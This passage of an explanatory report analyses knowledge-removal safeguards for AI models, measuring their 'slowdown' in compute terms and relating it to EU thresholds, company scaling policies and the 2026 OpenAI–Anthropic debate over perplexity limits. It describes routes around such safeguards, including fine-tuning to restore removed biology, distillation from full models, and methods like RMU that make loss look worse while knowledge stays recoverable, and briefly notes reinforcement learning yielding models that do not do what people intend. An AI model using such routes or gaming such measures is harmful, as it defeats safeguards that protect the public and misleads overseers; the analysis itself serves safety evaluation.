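| 100 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 7,000 | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |

Because of the logarithm, errors in the slowdown matter less here than elsewhere. A 10% error in the scaling exponent could change a slowdown of 7,000 to anything from 3,100 to 18,700, but at tenfold annual growth the delay would only range from 3.5 to 4.3 years. For the same reason, increasing the slowdown from 30 to 7,000 adds only 2.4 years of delay.

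The formula treats the slowdown as constant, although in the experiments it rose with model size. The delay depends on the slowdown at the size where the safeguarded model becomes dangerous, which may be much larger than any model the developer has tested. Suppose the slowdown is 100 for a model trained with C*, and the filtered models' scaling exponent is half the baseline's. The baseline compute that matches the filtered model then grows only 3.2-fold a year, so the delay is four years. If the slowdown instead halved with every tenfold increase in compute, the delay would be about a year and a half.

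### Finding the danger level

A loss curve doesn't show C*, the level of effective compute where danger begins, so a developer has to find it by testing ordinary models on dangerous tasks, or by running trials in which some people have a model's help and others don't. The developer can then use effective compute to extend the results from ordinary models to safeguarded ones.

Finding C* exactly would require training a dangerous ordinary model, which most developers would rather avoid. They could instead use the largest ordinary model that has passed the tests. If that model took 10²⁴ FLOP, a safeguard with a slowdown of 100 would let them train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP with the same assurance. This limit may be stricter than necessary, since C* may be higher than 10²⁴ FLOP. It is also valid only if a filtered model performs dangerous tasks no better than an ordinary model with the same loss,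 which is doubtful when the two learned from different data.

An error in C* has the same effect on the date as an equal error in the slowdown. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and experts disagree about C* by a factor of ten, their estimates of the date will differ by a year. Experts will probably still disagree somewhat even with good tests, because ability usually rises gradually and someone has to decide how much help for an attacker is too much.

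The tests also have to cover the model as people will use it. Davidson and colleagues found that giving a model tools improved its performance on some tasks as much as increasing its training compute more than 20 times. If tools helped a similar amount in virology, a danger level measured on a model without them would be 20 times too high. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that error would shorten the delay by 1.3 years.

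Evaluators already have trouble keeping up with general progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Predicting abilities from loss instead is also difficult. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to a chart of OpenAI's losses by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

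### The slowdown at frontier scale

The largest models with a published compute ratio had 5 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The EU's legal threshold for the most advanced models is 10²⁵ FLOP, over 3,000 times as much. Roland and colleagues' experiment covered four orders of magnitude of compute, so applying their trend at the EU threshold means extending it by about another three and a half. The 7,000-fold slowdown comes from smaller models, and the threshold is about 25,000 times their training compute.

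Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might also reverse at some larger scale, but they think filtering would still be useful. A model working out an unfamiliar subject would need to reason about it at length in writing, and a classifier could inspect that reasoning for signs of misuse. This would help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that has released the model for anyone to download.

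Labeling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but the developer of a frontier model may have no stronger model to label its data. When Rathi and Radford deliberately worsened their labels, the slowdown shrank sharply. But recognizing medical text is much easier than practicing medicine, so a classifier may not have to be as capable as the model it protects.

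It is also unclear whether a slowdown measured just after pretraining, the first and main stage of training on text, would survive the later stages. Roland and colleagues write that instruction tuning and training from human feedback could either reinforce the separation between subjects or erode it. Anthropic's summary of their research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, adds that the company hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. For those abilities, a developer could increase the slowdown only by making the model worse at things it should do well.

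### What an attacker could use instead

A safeguard on one model doesn't prevent misuse of others. Suppose a developer's safeguard delays attackers by two years, but another developer releases an unprotected model nine months behind the frontier. Attackers who can use the second model get the dangerous ability after nine months. With tenfold annual growth, nine months corresponds to a slowdown of 10^0.75, or about 5.6. A larger slowdown wouldn't delay these attackers any further, so a 7,000-fold slowdown would be no more effective against them than a 30-fold one. If the unprotected model is already past the danger level, no slowdown would delay them at all.

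This gives developers a reason to adopt safeguards together, especially those who release their models' parameters. Filtering has an advantage over refusal training and output classifiers because it still has some effect after people download the model. The cap also applies to a developer's own older models that it released before it started filtering.

Giving trusted users access creates another way around the safeguard. A developer that uses deletable modules might offer the full model to vetted laboratories and a version without virology to everyone else. Even if the public version had a high slowdown, someone with access to the full version could train another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. The second model could learn virology with much less compute than the ordinary baseline needs, because its training text would consist of clear answers rather than scattered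 web pages.

The slowdown k doesn't measure how much compute an attacker who has the model's weights would need to restore the removed knowledge. Restoring biology to the SGTM model trained on Wikipedia took about 5% of the original training compute, although the slowdown was 100. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with the unfiltered baseline, even though the slowdown rose over the same range of sizes. A threshold of k × C* is therefore better suited to hosted models that users can't fine-tune on data of their choice. For a model that anyone can download, the developer would need to consider whether a likely attacker could obtain the missing text and pay for the training.

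### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Governments and companies already use training compute to decide which models need more attention. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

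The Commission now has stronger powers to enforce the threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, adds that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

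The legal threshold and C* have different purposes. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP means that the law should treat a model as a possible source of systemic risk, not that the model is dangerous. The threshold also counts all of a model's training, whatever the subject. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP had a 100-fold slowdown in virology, it would perform in virology like an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be relevant evidence about biological risk, but the model would still have the full benefit of its training in cybersecurity and every other subject, so the slowdown alone would be a weak reason to exempt it.

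The EU's guidelines have a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. As Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, a modifier takes on a provider's obligations if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest that using more than a third of the original training compute indicates such a change. Restoring a removed subject could take far less, since 5% was enough to restore biology to the SGTM model. A regulator who relied on compute alone would miss this kind of change, even though it could matter more for safety than much more training on harmless text.

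Companies have used effective compute mainly to decide when to run tests. The first versions of three company policies set these intervals:

| Policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Time between tests at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) | 2-fold | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | 4-fold | 7.2 months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | 6-fold | 9.3 months |

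All three companies have since revised their policies, but the original versions still show how a compute trigger can work. The original Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which a trigger based on training compute could miss.

A developer could apply this kind of trigger to each removed subject, for example by repeating the virology tests whenever the model's matched baseline compute in virology had risen fourfold. If the slowdown grows with scale, these tests would happen less often than tests based on total compute. An error in the estimated slowdown would cause a test to be run early or late, which is a much smaller problem than using the same number to decide that no test is needed. The developer would still need regular tests to account for better tools and later stages of training.

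### Why a matched compute figure needs a date

Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a better model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later, far below the EU's threshold. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, but a fixed number will always need such revisions.

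A slowdown can become misleading in the same way. Suppose that in 2026 a developer trains a filtered model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and that an ordinary model reaches the same virology loss with 10²² FLOP, so the slowdown is 100. In 2028, a researcher compares the old filtered model with a baseline trained by newer methods that are 36 times as efficient. This baseline reaches the same loss with 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the slowdown appears to be 3,600 even though the safeguard is no stronger.

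Mixing the dates the other way round makes a new safeguard look too weak. If the researcher trains a filtered model with 2028 methods and places its loss on the 2026 baseline curve, the better methods will hide part of the safeguard's effect. A fair comparison uses the same methods for the filtered and baseline models. If the improvements help both equally, the efficiency gain cancels out and the slowdown stays at 100.

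The danger level doesn't benefit from this cancellation. Suppose that C* is 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026 methods, and that a developer trains a new model every year with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and a constant 100-fold slowdown. In 2026 the safeguarded model's virology is at a hundredth of the danger level. With methods improving sixfold a year, it reaches the danger level after

log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years,

although the developer has bought no additional compute. A policy that limited the model to k × C* in raw FLOP would permit it for as long as nobody updated C*.

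Any matched compute figure should therefore come with the date and details of the baseline's training, including the model design, training data and learning-rate schedule. An example is "10²² FLOP by our 2026 recipe", with the recipe described alongside. Developers can update the lower part of the reference curve with little compute, because strongly safeguarded models match small baselines. Updating C* is harder because it requires large ordinary models and new tests of dangerous ability.

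The sixfold estimate describes general capability, so it is only a rough guide for a single subject. A new method could help a model with mathematics much more than with virology. Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in large models than in small ones, so developers can't safely correct an old curve by dividing all its compute figures by six.

### Indices built from benchmarks

One alternative to loss is an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical method called item response theory. As the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and it can estimate a model's ability even if the model has taken only some of the tests. In a common form,

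expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. The statistical fit estimates all three from the scores that models have achieved.

An index of this kind covers the finished model, including any gains from reinforcement learning, so it is more relevant to a risk threshold than the loss of a model after pretraining alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it examined as over the two before. The change came in about April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

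Researchers could also use an index to calculate a slowdown. Suppose that ordinary models gain 5 points on a virology index with every tenfold increase in compute, and that a safeguard lowers a model's score by 8 points. The slowdown is then 10^(8/5), or about 40. The index could include easy benchmarks so that weak models score above the level of guessing, which they may not do on a single exam. A general index wouldn't work, because virology makes up so little of it that a model could lose all its knowledge of the subject and keep almost the same score.

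The units of an index are harder to interpret than compute. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* gives them some meaning by comparison: the average yearly improvement among leading models is about the same as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success at all would be transformative, so a small rise in the score could matter enormously. Converting an index to compute makes two safeguards easier to compare but doesn't remove this problem, because a tenfold change in compute can also mean a small or large change in danger.

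Indices can differ between organizations too. *Epoch AI*, a related summary, describes how Anthropic adapted the index using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The adapted version's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic used this version in the safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

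In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed whether loss could set limits on AI development in general. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the exchange on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing companies' models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. He also published measurements of OpenAI's own models, although companies usually keep such measurements secret.

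*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, which is that developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expected transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not know what they would be and acknowledged that developers might not be testing for them yet.

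On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a broader case for limits. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that under their proposal, companies would agree on how capable superintelligent systems may become and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

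Loss after pretraining doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports scores that Kaplan cited from Anthropic's internal index (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

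Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

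Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity before further training, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading companies, limiting perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it applies to them, especially since companies facing a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

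Mowshowitz observes that, in OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the models became much more capable. Loss then improved substantially by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz still considers loss a useful measure, and quotes a METR employee's view that it is better than raw compute for pacing development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss, unlike one on FLOP, wouldn't need updating each time a new method reached the same loss with less compute.

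### Which objections apply to removed capabilities

The objection about reinforcement learning applies to every slowdown measured right after pretraining. A filtered model could later practice reading papers, using software and planning experiments, and become more useful in virology while its loss on virology articles stayed the same. The ordinary baseline would improve as well, so the slowdown on tasks could rise or fall. To find out, researchers would have to give the filtered model and its matched baselines the same further training and compare them on tasks. Training small baselines this way would take little compute, but they may be too weak to learn much from it.

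Developers could also game this measure, because a higher loss on the removed subject makes the slowdown look larger. Methods such as RMU can easily raise that loss while leaving the knowledge recoverable. A trick that makes a model look worse at everything would also raise its loss on retained subjects, where the developer wants a low loss. A general limit on perplexity lacks this check. A trick that affects only virology would pass the check, so an outside evaluator would still need to fine-tune the model and see how quickly it relearned the subject.

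Kaplan's concern about incentives also applies to a slowdown target, though in a different form. The target doesn't limit pretraining, so it wouldn't in itself push developers toward reinforcement learning. But it could lead them to choose the safeguard with the highest loss over the one that is hardest to undo, and Glarou and Jaggi's results show that these can be different safeguards. Adding a target for how hard a safeguard is to undo would reduce this incentive.

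The difficulty of comparing companies mostly doesn't carry over. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also warned against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, because each company used its own data and units.

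Suppose two models have the same total loss of 3,000 nats on a text, but one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 2.31 and 1.76, even though they predict the text equally well. A slowdown avoids this distortion because each company compares its safeguarded model with baselines that split text the same way, so the way text is split changes both losses by the same factor. The choice of test articles and training data still matters. A common limit on matched baseline compute would need a shared set of articles and a dated baseline recipe that every company could reproduce.
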